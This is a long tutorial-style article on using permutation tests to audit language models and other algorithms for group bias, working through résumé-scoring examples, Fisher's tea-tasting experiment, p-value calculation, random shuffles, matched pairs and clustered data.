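# Permutation Tests for Group Bias in Model Predictions: How Shuffling Labels Works and What Non-Significant Results Show

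## Bias audits, stimuli and the logic of a significance test

A permutation test compares an observed result with the results of reshuffling the labels on the same data. A bias audit checks whether a model's outputs differ between groups of people, so the labels mark the groups, such as women and men or Black and white job applicants. The test measures how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur if the labels were unrelated to the outputs.

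In a hypothetical audit, an auditor collects eight résumés from candidates with similar experience and removes the names. The auditor draws lots to choose four résumés to receive names common in group A, and gives the other four names common in group B. A language model then scores each résumé from 0 to 100. The group A résumés score 78, 74, 71 and 69, for a mean of 73. The group B résumés score 73, 70, 66 and 63, for a mean of 68. The difference in means is 5 points in favor of group A.

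A stimulus is a test item given to the model. Here each stimulus is a résumé with a name on it; other audits use prompts, single words or photographs of faces. A group label assigns each stimulus to a group, and the gap is the difference between the groups in the output being audited. Auditors compare scores, yes-or-no decisions, salary estimates and error rates.

The 5-point gap may come from the names or from chance. The eight résumés differ in quality, and the random draw may have put group A names on the stronger ones, in which case even a model that ignored names would have produced a gap. Running the model again does not show which explanation is right, because it may return the same eight scores every time. The chance comes from which résumés the auditor picked and which names were put on them. A significance test estimates how large a gap this kind of chance tends to produce.

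An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used this kind of design on a much larger scale. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, gave each a random name signalling gender and race, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score them from 0 to 100. Women scored 0.452 points higher than men on average, and Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men. Both gaps are less than a tenth of the gap in the eight-résumé audit, but luck is a far worse explanation for them because good and bad résumés even out over hundreds of thousands of draws, but not over eight. The gaps are still large enough to matter. If an employer hired every candidate with a score of 80 or more, about 35% of the candidates would get a job, and a Black man's chance would be 1.4 percentage points below that of a similar white man.

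### Who assigns the group label

An and colleagues chose the names themselves, a design economists call a correspondence experiment, after field studies in which researchers send employers made-up applications that differ only in a signal of identity. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) proposed using this method to audit language models and tried it on applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. The researchers altered details that suggest an applicant's race and gender, such as the name, and found moderate disparities in the models' assessments.

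An auditor who controls the group label can test the same résumé under both labels. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, employment history, age and gender, giving one profile in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They asked fourteen models whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. The models released from 2024 onward showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of candidates with Black names. Since only the names differ within a pair, a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the names or what they suggest.

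How much a significant difference establishes depends on what the label consists of. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one female and one male for each of six racial or ethnic groups. They had five models estimate a salary for each version in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior human-resources expert. The mean estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But besides the names, the male and female versions had different pronouns and descriptions, with adjectives like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A follow-up on 300 résumés kept the descriptions the same and varied only the name, title and pronouns. The male version then got a detectably higher estimate from three of four models in the recruiter's role, and from one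 of four in the senior expert's. The main comparison therefore measures the combined effect of several cues, which no significance test can separate afterwards.

Researchers cannot randomly assign race to real applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million job applications that algorithms from the vendor pymetrics had screened using online games. About 40% of the applicants had reported their race. The algorithms recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. With this many people, a gap of 5.8 points is far larger than chance would produce. But the two groups may also differ in the jobs they apply for, their schooling or how they play the games. The gap affects real people, but it does not show whether the algorithms would treat the same person differently under another label, and the game data do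 not explicitly include race.

An audit with assigned labels isolates a cause, usually on artificial material, while an audit of real applicants measures what happened to them without establishing the cause. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, gives priority to data from real applicants. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors must use "historical data" from actual use of a tool, but may use "test data" when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has not specified what counts as statistically significant.

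### Eight cups of tea

The British statistician Ronald Fisher explained the reasoning behind permutation tests in 1935 with an experiment about tea. In *Randomization Inference*, Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025) trace the approach to this experiment and cite three papers by E. J. G. Pitman, from 1937 and 1938, as further classical work.

Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprint of the 1935 text, begins with a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four in each way, and serves them in random order. The lady knows there are four of each kind, and her task is to divide the cups into two sets of four according to which went in first.

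Her chance of succeeding by guessing depends on how many sets of four cups she could choose. She has 8 cups to choose from for her first pick, then 7, 6 and 5, which makes 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 sequences. Each set of four cups appears in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 possible sets. Only one is entirely right, so someone who tastes no difference will choose it with probability 1/70, or about 1.4%.

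Suppose instead that she gets three of the four milk-first cups right and one wrong. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to do that. Fisher also counts the one perfect division, which gives 17 chances in 70, or 24%. He includes the better result because a particular outcome can be rare without being impressive, so the test uses the probability that guessing would do as well as she did or better. At 24%, her score is no real evidence that she can taste the difference.

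The calculation depends on randomly choosing which cups get milk first. The cups will inevitably differ in thickness, and the tea will grow stronger between the first pouring and the last, but Fisher argues that the cups need not be identical. Whichever four the lady picks, and for whatever reason, a random choice of the milk-first cups has exactly 1 chance in 70 of matching hers, provided that whether milk or tea went in first does not influence her. In his counterexample, every milk-first cup has sugar in it and no tea-first cup does. A lady who noticed only the sugar would separate the two groups correctly and get the cups either all right or all wrong, so her chance of complete success would be 35 in 70.

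The same mistake can occur in an audit of a language model. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on applications under names that signalled different races. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, they found an apparent gap of 0.32 against Black names. But the two groups of names had appeared on different applications. The applications with Black names had averaged 2.96 on a five-point scale even under the original wording, and the others 3.39. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

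The eight-résumé audit has the same structure as Fisher's experiment. The résumés correspond to the cups, the names to the order of pouring, and the model's scores to the lady's judgment. There are again 70 ways to assign four group A labels to eight items, and a permutation test compares the gap under the actual labelling with the gaps under all 70.

### The terms of a significance test

The null hypothesis is the claim that the test can reject. In the tea experiment, it is that the order of pouring does not affect the lady's judgments, and in the résumé audit, it is that the names do not affect the scores. With real applicants, no one assigned the labels, so the null hypothesis is instead that the groups' outputs follow the same distribution.

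The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A perfect sorting of the cups has a p-value of 1/70, and a sorting with three right and one wrong has a p-value of 17/70. Because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is not the probability that it is true.

The significance level is the probability below which the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant. Researchers should fix it before they see the data. Fisher described 5% as "usual and convenient", and it remains the most common choice, though it has no special mathematical justification. The experiment must also be large enough for a result to reach the chosen level. In a tea-tasting test with three cups of each kind, there are only 20 possible divisions, so even a perfect score has a 1 in 20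 probability of occurring by chance. An experimenter who wants a lower probability needs more cups.

A false alarm, or Type I error, is a rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. If a model's outputs do not depend on the labels, a 5% significance level caps the chance of a false alarm in a single test at 5%. Across fourteen such models, an auditor should expect up to 0.7 false alarms, and the chance of at least one could be about a half if the tests are independent. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, so they also checked their results against a stricter threshold of 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. Two models had racial gaps that were significant at the 5% level but not at the stricter threshold. Grok 4.1 Fast's gap had a p-value of 0.019, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's had one of 0.041.

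A miss, or Type II error, is a failure to reject a null hypothesis that is false. If the lady is usually right but sometimes slips, the eight-cup experiment will often miss her ability, because a single mix-up raises her p-value from 1.4% to 24%. Fisher's remedy is to use more cups. With six of each kind, there are 924 ways to divide them into two sets of six. One is perfect and 36 have one cup of each kind in the wrong set, so she can make a single mix-up and still pass with a p-value of 37/924, or 4%.

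Power is the probability that a test will reject the null hypothesis when a gap of a stated size exists. The size matters because a test that nearly always detects a gap of 10 points may nearly always miss a gap of 1 point. Fisher thought the idea of a miss had no meaning for a plain test of significance, because the null hypothesis predicts only what happens when it is true. To calculate power, the auditor does have to go beyond the null hypothesis and assume a specific gap size.

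### Other procedures that shuffle

The permutation test for group bias shuffles the group labels after the model has made its predictions, without changing the model or the predictions. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) adapted it to check whether a model performs equally well for two groups on any metric the auditor picks. Two other machine learning procedures have similar names. Researchers sometimes retrain a model on shuffled labels to see how well it does by chance, as Jiang, Wu and Qin (2026) did in *SliceMap* with a network that classifies brain scans as male or female. Analysts also shuffle the values of one input feature across the test items to measure how heavily the model relies on that feature, based on how much its accuracy drops.

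### What "bias" means in an audit

"Bias" here means a measured difference between groups, in either direction, whether or not it is unfair. Whether a difference is unfair depends on what the output is used for, what explains the difference and which idea of fairness one holds. DiCiccio and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what makes a model fair. Gao and colleagues regard a gap in favour of Black names as no more acceptable in a hiring tool than a gap in favour of white names. That is an ethical judgment, and a reader could reject it and still accept their p-values.

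Under US guidance on employment discrimination, a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. In the enormous pymetrics dataset, the overall rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then repeated the comparison for each job separately, as the guidance requires, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. New York's audit law sets no such threshold. Employers must publish the selection rates and the ratios between groups, but the law does not require them to act on the results, which it leaves to city, state and federal discrimination laws.

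## How shuffling the labels gives a null distribution and a p-value

Suppose the auditor repeats the résumé audit with eight new résumés, again drawing lots to decide which four carry group A names. Group A scores 72, 75, 78 and 81, and group B scores 70, 71, 74 and 77. The means are 76.5 and 73, so the gap is 3.5 points in favour of group A. To find out how often the lots alone would produce a gap that large, the auditor redraws the lots on paper, keeping each résumé's score the same.

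### The procedure

1. Collect one output for each stimulus and keep the outputs fixed from then on. The model does not run again.
2. Choose a test statistic and compute it with the actual labels. Here it is the mean of group A minus the mean of group B, which is 3.5.
3. Reassign the labels, keeping the group sizes. Any four of the eight scores get the label A and the other four get B, whatever names the résumés really carried.
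4. Compute the same statistic with the new labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, either for every possible reassignment or for a large random sample of them. The values obtained form the null distribution.
6. Count the values that are at least as extreme as the observed one. Their share of the null distribution is the p-value.

Each shuffle keeps the group sizes the same because the lots always gave four names to each group. Shuffling labels across all the items suits separate résumés like these, but matched pairs, in which the model scores the same résumé under both names, need a different shuffle.

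The null distribution depends on these eight scores. Eight other résumés would have different scores and give a different list of gaps, so an auditor has to compute the cutoff for each data set and cannot look it up in a table.

### Seventy divisions of eight scores

The 70 ways to label four of the eight scores A produce gaps from −6 to 6 points. Eight of them favour group A by at least 3.5 points:

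| Scores labelled A | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| 81, 78, 77, 75 | 6.0 |
| 81, 78, 77, 74 | 5.5 |
| 81, 78, 77, 72 | 4.5 |
| 81, 78, 75, 74 | 4.5 |
| 81, 78, 77, 71 | 4.0 |
| 81, 77, 75, 74 | 4.0 |
| 81, 78, 77, 70 | 3.5 |
| 81, 78, 75, 72 (the actual labels) | 3.5 |

Swapping A and B in each row gives eight more divisions, which favour group B by the same amounts. An auditor looking for a gap in either direction counts all 16, so the two-sided p-value is 16/70, or 0.23. If the names had no effect, drawing lots would still produce a gap at least this large almost a quarter of the time. The 5-point gap in the first audit has an only slightly lower p-value of 12/70, or 0.17.

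A one-sided test counts only the eight divisions in the table and gives a p-value of 8/70, or 0.11. It is legitimate if the auditor decided before seeing the scores that only an advantage for group A would matter. Picking the direction afterwards doubles the chance of a false alarm. Auditors usually care about gaps in both directions, so the two-sided test is the default.

### The smallest p-value a design allows

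The largest gap these scores can produce is 6 points, when one group has the four highest scores. Two of the 70 divisions do that, one for each group, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The next largest gap, 5.5 points, has a p-value of 4/70, or 0.057. An audit with four résumés per group can therefore reach significance at the 5% level only if every résumé in one group outscores every résumé in the other.

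With three résumés per group, there are 20 ways to divide the résumés into two groups, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Even if the model gave 100 to every group A résumé and 0 to every group B résumé, the result would not be significant at the 5% level. With five per group, there are 252 ways, and the p-value can be as low as 2/252, or about 0.008.

When the groups differ in size, the smallest possible p-value depends on the definition of the two-sided p-value. Three résumés in one group and five in the other allow 56 divisions. Swapping the two labels would change the group sizes, so the most extreme division has no counterpart with an equal gap in the opposite direction. If the auditor compares gaps by their absolute size, the p-value can therefore fall to 1/56, or 0.018. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, instead doubles the smaller of the two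 one-sided p-values, which makes the minimum 2/56, or 0.036. The two definitions agree for a difference in means between groups of equal size.

This limit also affects published audits. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated faces with four Western and four Chinese image models and tested whether the two groups of models were biased to different degrees. They gave each model a score from 0 to 1 for how far the gender mix of its faces differed from that of the world's population, and did the same for race and age. For each attribute, they then compared the average scores under all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. The gender scores averaged 0.157 higher for the Western models, and 14 of the 70 divisions gave a gap at least that large, so the p-value was 0.200. For age, the gap was 0.013 and the p-value was 0.886. For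 race, the gap was 0.000, which every division equals or exceeds, so the p-value was 1.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the p-value could not have been lower than 0.029, and still take the three results as confirming that the two sets of models are statistically indistinguishable. That is true in a narrow sense, but the test would have reached significance for gender only if all four models from one region had been more skewed than all four from the other. Computing the scores from 8,000 faces does not lower the minimum p-value, because the test shuffles the labels of the eight models.

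### Why the false alarm rate stays below the chosen level

The test relies on the sharp null, the hypothesis that the two groups' outputs have exactly the same distribution. If the names do not affect the scores, any random assignment of the names would have produced the same eight scores, so each of the 70 gaps was equally likely to be the one the auditor observed.

Without random assignment, the auditor must assume that the items are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of the data. This holds if the scores are independent and come from the same distribution. The probability of seeing 72, 75, 78 and 81 in one group and 70, 71, 74 and 77 in the other is then a product of eight factors, one per score, and swapping scores between the groups leaves the product unchanged. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) reserves the name "randomization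 test" for experiments in which the experimenter assigned treatments at random, as in Fisher's tea experiment. The calculation can be the same without random assignment, but the justification differs. Image models were not randomly assigned to be Chinese or not, so the comparison between regions depends on exchangeability.

Either way, the chance of a false alarm is at most the significance level, for any number of items and any shape of distribution. Ritzwoller and colleagues give a short proof, which they credit to Hoeffding's *The Large-Sample Power of Tests Based on Permutations of Observations* (1952). For the résumés, the proof goes as follows.

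The eight scores can be labelled in 70 ways. If we ran the test on each labelled version as if it were the real result, shuffling the labels would always produce the same 70 gaps, because every version contains the same eight scores. At the 5% level, the test can reject only the versions with the most extreme 5% of those gaps, which is at most three versions because 5% of 70 is 3.5. Under the sharp null, the real data are equally likely to be any of the 70 versions, so the chance of rejection is at most 3/70, which is below 5%. The 5% limit holds for any eight scores the model might have given, so it also holds on average over all of them.

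Let X be the labelled data, M the number of relabellings and α the significance level. Write gX for the data after relabelling g, and let φ equal 1 if the test rejects and 0 if it does not. The sum of φ(gX) over all M relabellings is at most Mα. Under the sharp null, gX has the same distribution as X, so φ(gX) has the same expected value as φ(X). Taking expectations of the sum gives M × E[φ(X)] ≤ Mα, so E[φ(X)] ≤ α. Since φ is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of a false alarm.

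The proof requires the list of gaps to be the same whichever labelling one starts from, and some sensible-looking shuffles don't meet this requirement. Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn against "balanced" permutations, which several studies have used. In a balanced relabelling, each new group takes half its members from the old group A and half from the old group B. With four items per group, 36 of the 70 divisions qualify. The list then depends on the starting labelling and leaves out the actual labelling. Suppose group A had received 81, 78, 77 and 74, for a gap of 5.5 points. No balanced relabelling of those data produces a gap above 3.5, so the auditor would count zero cases out of 36 and reject the null hypothesis. With all 70 divisions, the p-value is 0.057. For these eight scores, the balanced shuffle raises the chance of a false alarm from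 2/70 to 4/70, which is above 5%.

The guarantee also covers only the sharp null. DiCiccio and colleagues point out that it can fail under the weak null, where the groups share a mean or an error rate but may differ in other ways.

### Ties and coarse p-values

Two rows of the table, the actual labelling and the one that swaps 75 and 72 for 77 and 70, have a gap of exactly 3.5 points. The p-value includes both because it counts gaps "at least as large" as the observed one. Counting only larger gaps would leave 12 divisions and lower the p-value from 0.23 to 0.17.

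Rounding errors can hide such ties. Two equal gaps can differ in the sixteenth decimal place when computed, so the program fails to count one of them. In an example from SciPy's documentation, which correlates four pairs of numbers, this error lowers the p-value from 0.167 to 0.146. SciPy treats nearly equal values as equal to prevent this, and its documentation recommends statistics that use whole numbers where possible. In the résumé audit, the auditor can avoid the problem by comparing group A's total score, because with fixed scores and group sizes a higher total always means a larger gap.

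Ties are far more common when the output is a yes or a no. Suppose the model advances four of the eight applicants. The gap then depends only on how many of the four belong to group A, so many divisions give the same gap. If three come from group A and one from group B, the selection rates are 75% and 25%, but the two-sided p-value is 34/70, or 0.49. The tea experiment has the same structure. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* lists 1/70, 17/70, 53/70 and 69/70 as the significance levels below 100% that a one-sided test of it can match exactly. No exact level is available between 1.4% and 24%, so an experimenter who sets the level at 5% is actually testing at 1.4%.

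The eight scores show a milder version of this. At the 5% level, the test rejects only for a gap of 6 points in either direction, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/70, or 2.9%. Statisticians call a test conservative when its false alarm rate is below the chosen level. The lower rate also means that the test misses more real gaps.

Hoeffding's construction uses a random decision to bring the chance of a false alarm to exactly 5%, which allows 3.5 rejections among the 70 divisions. The auditor always rejects for the two divisions with a gap of 6 points, which leaves 1.5 rejections for the two with a gap of 5.5 points. In those two cases, the auditor rejects with a probability of 1.5/2, or 75%. Most auditors accept the conservative version instead, since few people would want chance to decide whether a vendor passes an audit, and Hemerik and Goeman note that the random decision makes the result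 harder to reproduce.

### Drawing the shuffles at random

The number of possible divisions grows quickly with group size. With 10 résumés per group, there are 184,756, which a computer handles easily, but with 20 per group there are about 138 billion. Dwass (1957), in *Modified Randomization Tests for Nonparametric Hypotheses*, proposed using a random sample of the permutations instead, and this is now the usual practice. SciPy makes 9,999 random draws by default, but uses every division if there are 9,999 or fewer.

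Audits of generative models commonly use about 10,000 shuffles. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compares the objects that image models draw for a neutral prompt with those they draw for a prompt that mentions a demographic group. The researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times for each of 360 combinations of model, object and group. They found significant differences at the 5% level in 292 combinations, while chance alone would produce at most about 18 on average.

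Suppose an auditor draws m random shuffles and b of them give a gap at least as extreme as the observed one. The obvious p-value is b/m, the share of shuffles that match or beat the real result. It is a good estimate of the p-value from the full list, but as a p-value in its own right it is too small. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the right formula is

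p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The extra 1 counts the actual labelling. Under the sharp null, the actual labelling is one more random draw from the possible labellings, so the observed gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 gaps. If b shuffles give a gap at least as large, the observed gap is in place b + 1 from the top. Ignoring ties, the chance of a place at least that high is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

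The same reasoning shows how far using b/m as the p-value raises the false alarm rate above 5%. When there are no ties and very many possible divisions, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. With 100 shuffles, b/m is at or below 5% when b is from 0 to 5. Those are six of the 101 possible values, so the false alarm rate is 5.9%. The rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, with 20 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000.

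For a single test at the 5% level with thousands of shuffles, the difference hardly matters. It matters much more when an auditor runs many tests against a stricter threshold, because b/m can be exactly zero, which passes any threshold. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics in which 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them. The true p-value is never zero, because the full list of divisions includes the actual labelling, which matches its own gap. Looking at only some of the divisions cannot provide stronger evidence than looking at all of them.

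Hemerik and Goeman found a gap in Phipson and Smyth's argument, which treats the shuffled data sets as independent samples from the null hypothesis even though they all reuse the same scores. The formula is still correct, but its proof has to take the scores as given and again requires drawing from the full set of relabellings. Randomly sampling balanced permutations is therefore as faulty as using all of them. Hemerik and Goeman's proof covers draws with and without repetition and allows for ties.

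When shuffles can repeat, (b + 1)/(m + 1) gives a p-value slightly larger than the exact one, because some shuffles may reproduce the actual labelling. For a one-sided test with five items per group and 100 shuffles, none of which reaches the observed gap, the formula gives 0.0099, while Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact value of 0.0080. The difference shrinks toward zero as the number of possible ways to divide the items into groups grows.

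### How many shuffles to draw

The number of shuffles, m, sets a second lower limit on the p-value, at 1/(m + 1). The auditor can easily lower this limit by running more shuffles, which only takes more computing time. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) tests seven language models on six demographic attributes, for a total of 42 tests, and uses a significance threshold of 0.05/42, or 1/840. With 100 shuffles per test, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/101, so no result could pass, however large the effect. Each test needs at least 839 shuffles, and the paper uses 10,000.

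The number of shuffles also limits precision. Two auditors with the same scores will draw different shuffles and get slightly different p-values. If the full-list p-value is p, the standard error of an estimate from m random shuffles is about the square root of p(1 − p)/m, so halving the error takes four times as many shuffles. In the eight-score example, where p is 0.23, the standard error is 0.013 with 999 shuffles and 0.004 with 9,999. *Permutation inference methods for multivariate meta-analysis* (2018) used this formula to choose 2,400 shuffles, which gives a standard error of 0.0044 at a p-value of 0.05.

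When the p-value is near the threshold, this noise can change whether the result is significant. A gap of 5.5 points between the eight résumés has a p-value of 0.057 on the full list. An auditor who drew 999 shuffles would have about a 15% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less and calling the gap significant. With 9,999 shuffles, the chance falls to about 0.1%. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) describes a case in which a fixed number of draws has a 7.8% chance of leading to a mistaken rejection. The guarantee on false alarms still holds, because it already allows for the random draws, but someone who repeats the audit may reach a different conclusion.

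An auditor should fix the number of shuffles in advance. Otherwise, the auditor could keep shuffling until the p-value happens to fall below 0.05, and then stop. Sequential methods let the auditor stop early when the answer is clear, but they follow rules that control the false alarm rate.

Round numbers of shuffles, such as 1,000, are slightly worse choices than 999. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that power rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as the number of shuffles increases. With 19 shuffles, a result is significant at the 5% level only if no shuffle reaches the observed gap, which gives a p-value of 1/20, or exactly 0.05. The same requirement holds up to 38 shuffles, so each shuffle added in that range lowers power by creating another chance to reach the gap. With 39 shuffles, the result is still significant if one of them reaches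 the gap. Power peaks when (m + 1) × α is a whole number, where m is the number of shuffles and α is the significance level, as with 999 and 9,999 shuffles at the 5% level. By the paper's formula, going from 999 to 1,000 shuffles lowers power by at most 0.3 percentage points.

None of these choices affects what the audit can reveal about the model. As the number of shuffles grows, the p-value for the eight scores approaches 16/70. A million shuffles would repeat the same 70 divisions thousands of times and only estimate that fraction more precisely. A smaller p-value requires more résumés or a larger gap. If the auditor had tested 32 résumés and each of the eight scores had occurred four times in its group, the gap would still be 3.5 points, but the p-value would be below 0.01.

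## Which labels may be shuffled: separate items, matched pairs and clusters

A shuffle may rearrange labels only in ways that would leave the probability of the data unchanged if the null hypothesis were true. If the auditor assigned the labels by drawing lots, every shuffle must be an assignment the lots could have produced. The eight-résumé audit allows all 70 divisions, but many audits allow fewer. Ritzwoller and colleagues call the general condition the "randomization hypothesis", which also covers changes other than swapping labels, such as reversing the sign of a difference.

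Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, worked out practical rules for brain-imaging studies in which researchers measure the same person several times and some participants are siblings. Their method groups related observations into blocks. Depending on the design, it either shuffles whole blocks, keeping each block's contents together, or shuffles observations only within their own block. Whole blocks can be swapped only if they have the same size and internal structure. Researchers need to know which observations are related, but they don't have to estimate how strongly.

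### Repeated answers to the same stimulus

Suppose the auditor sends each of the eight résumés to the model 100 times and gets the same score every time. The auditor now has 800 scores, 400 per group, and the gap is still 3.5 points. If the auditor shuffles the 800 labels separately, each shuffled group gets about half of the 100 copies of every résumé, so the two groups are almost identical. The shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The real gap is 14 times that, so none of 9,999 random shuffles would reach it, and the p-value would be 0.0001. With the eight résumés as units, the standard deviation is 2.67 points and the p-value is 0.23, as before.

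The lots assigned eight labels rather than 800, because all 100 copies of a résumé carried the same name. If the names have no effect, the lots still produce one of the 70 divisions, and 66 of those have a gap of half a point or more. The shuffle of 800 labels makes any gap that large significant at the 5% level, so its false alarm rate is 94%.

When the answers vary from one query to the next, repeating the query helps because the average of 100 answers is a more precise score than a single answer. The auditor can then shuffle the eight averages, one for each résumé. But more queries cannot remove the differences in quality between the résumés.

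Psychologists who experiment on language models face the same problem. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from the model's distribution, but treating them as independent participants inflates the sample size. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, rather than the number of responses.

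The choice of which unit to shuffle can change a test's conclusion. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier meant to detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. Each of the 22 participants had made at least 100 recordings, and each person's recordings appeared in both the training and the test data. The researchers shuffled the diagnoses by person, so that all of a person's recordings kept the same label, and retrained the classifier after each shuffle. They measured accuracy as the probability that the classifier ranks a random recording labelled as Parkinson's above a random one labelled as healthy, which is 0.5 for guessing. With the shuffled diagnoses, accuracy still centred on 0.95, because the classifier had learned to recognise individual voices. Its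 accuracy with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of that null distribution, so there was little evidence that it had learned anything about the disease. Shuffling the labels of individual recordings would have broken the link between voice and label and centred the null distribution near 0.5, and the classifier would then have seemed very good at detecting Parkinson's.

### When the name is the unit

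If the auditor puts the same few names on thousands of résumés, the right unit to shuffle is the name rather than the résumé. The group label belongs to the name, and each name may also affect the model's predictions in ways unrelated to group on every résumé that carries it.

Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested how a search model's scores for professional profiles change when only the first name changes. The 120 pairs of names, 33 professions and 14 profile templates gave 55,440 swaps, but these reuse the same 60 names, and Kong warns that they are not independent samples. To test whether race and gender predict a name's effect on the scores, Kong averaged each name's results over all professions and templates, leaving 60 values. For the part of the score that comes from words such as "who" and "is" in the query, the permutation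 p-value was 0.0059, or 0.024 after correction for four tests.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports an apparent group difference that came mostly from one name. Language models rated the pain of emergency patients whose names signalled race and sex, with two names per group. Google's gemma3 12B gave every other group slightly higher ratings than white men. The other groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher than those for Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than those for Todd Walsh, the other white male name. Using two names per group revealed this, but two are too few for a test that shuffles whole names between two groups. Four names can be divided into two groups of two in only six ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/6, or 0.33.

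### Matched pairs and the sign-flip test

Now suppose the auditor had paired the eight résumés by quality and tossed a coin for each pair to decide which résumé got the group A name. The scores, with group A first, are 72 and 70, 75 and 71, 78 and 74, and 81 and 77. The differences are 2, 4, 4 and 4 points, which again average 3.5.

The coins could not have given group A names to both scores in a pair, such as the 81 and the 77, so only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 70 divisions were possible. Swapping the names within a pair reverses the sign of its difference, so this is called a sign-flip test. The 16 average differences are 3.5 and 2.5 points (one way each), 1.5 and 0.5 points (three ways each), and the same values with a minus sign. Only 3.5 and −3.5 are at least as extreme as the observed average, so the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

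That is lower than the 0.23 from the unpaired shuffle, but it is also the lowest value that four pairs can give. All four differences already favour group A. If each had been 40 points, the p-value would still be 0.125. With n pairs, the minimum is 2/2ⁿ:

| Pairs | Ways the coins can land | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.004 |

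An audit with five pairs therefore cannot reach significance at the 5% level, and one with six can reach it only if all six differences have the same sign.

If the labels within each pair were not assigned by coin flip, the test must assume that, under the null hypothesis, each difference is as likely to take a given value as its negative. Ritzwoller and colleagues give the example of household finances before and after a policy change. If the differences average zero but are lopsided, with many small losses and a few large gains, the exact guarantee on the false alarm rate no longer holds, and the rate only approaches 5% as the number of pairs grows.

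Many audits submit each résumé twice, changing only the name, and this changes the hypothesis to be tested. Gao and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model give the same answer every time. A model that ignored names would then treat both profiles in every pair alike, so a single difference would be enough to show that names matter. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two profiles differently in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The remaining question is whether these differences favour one group, or whether the effects of individual names favour both groups equally.

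Of the 1,396 disagreements, White names won 953 and Black names 443. The other pairs have a difference of zero, which flipping the sign does not change, so the sign-flip test's p-value is the chance that 1,396 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, a standard approximation to this calculation. Each job posting supplied a cluster of four pairs, so they also averaged the four differences and treated each of the 6,006 postings as one observation. Every result that had been significant at the 0.001 level remained so.

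Clustering mattered far more for Young and Matthews, who wrote six cases of acute pain and compared seven other groups with white men on each case. With five repetitions and two names per group, each comparison had 60 pairs. The model gemma3 12B rated Hispanic women's pain 0.117 points higher than white men's, and flipping the 60 signs separately gave a p-value of 0.015 before correction for multiple tests. But the 60 pairs came from only six cases, and a case that happens to favour one group will tend to do so in all ten of its pairs.

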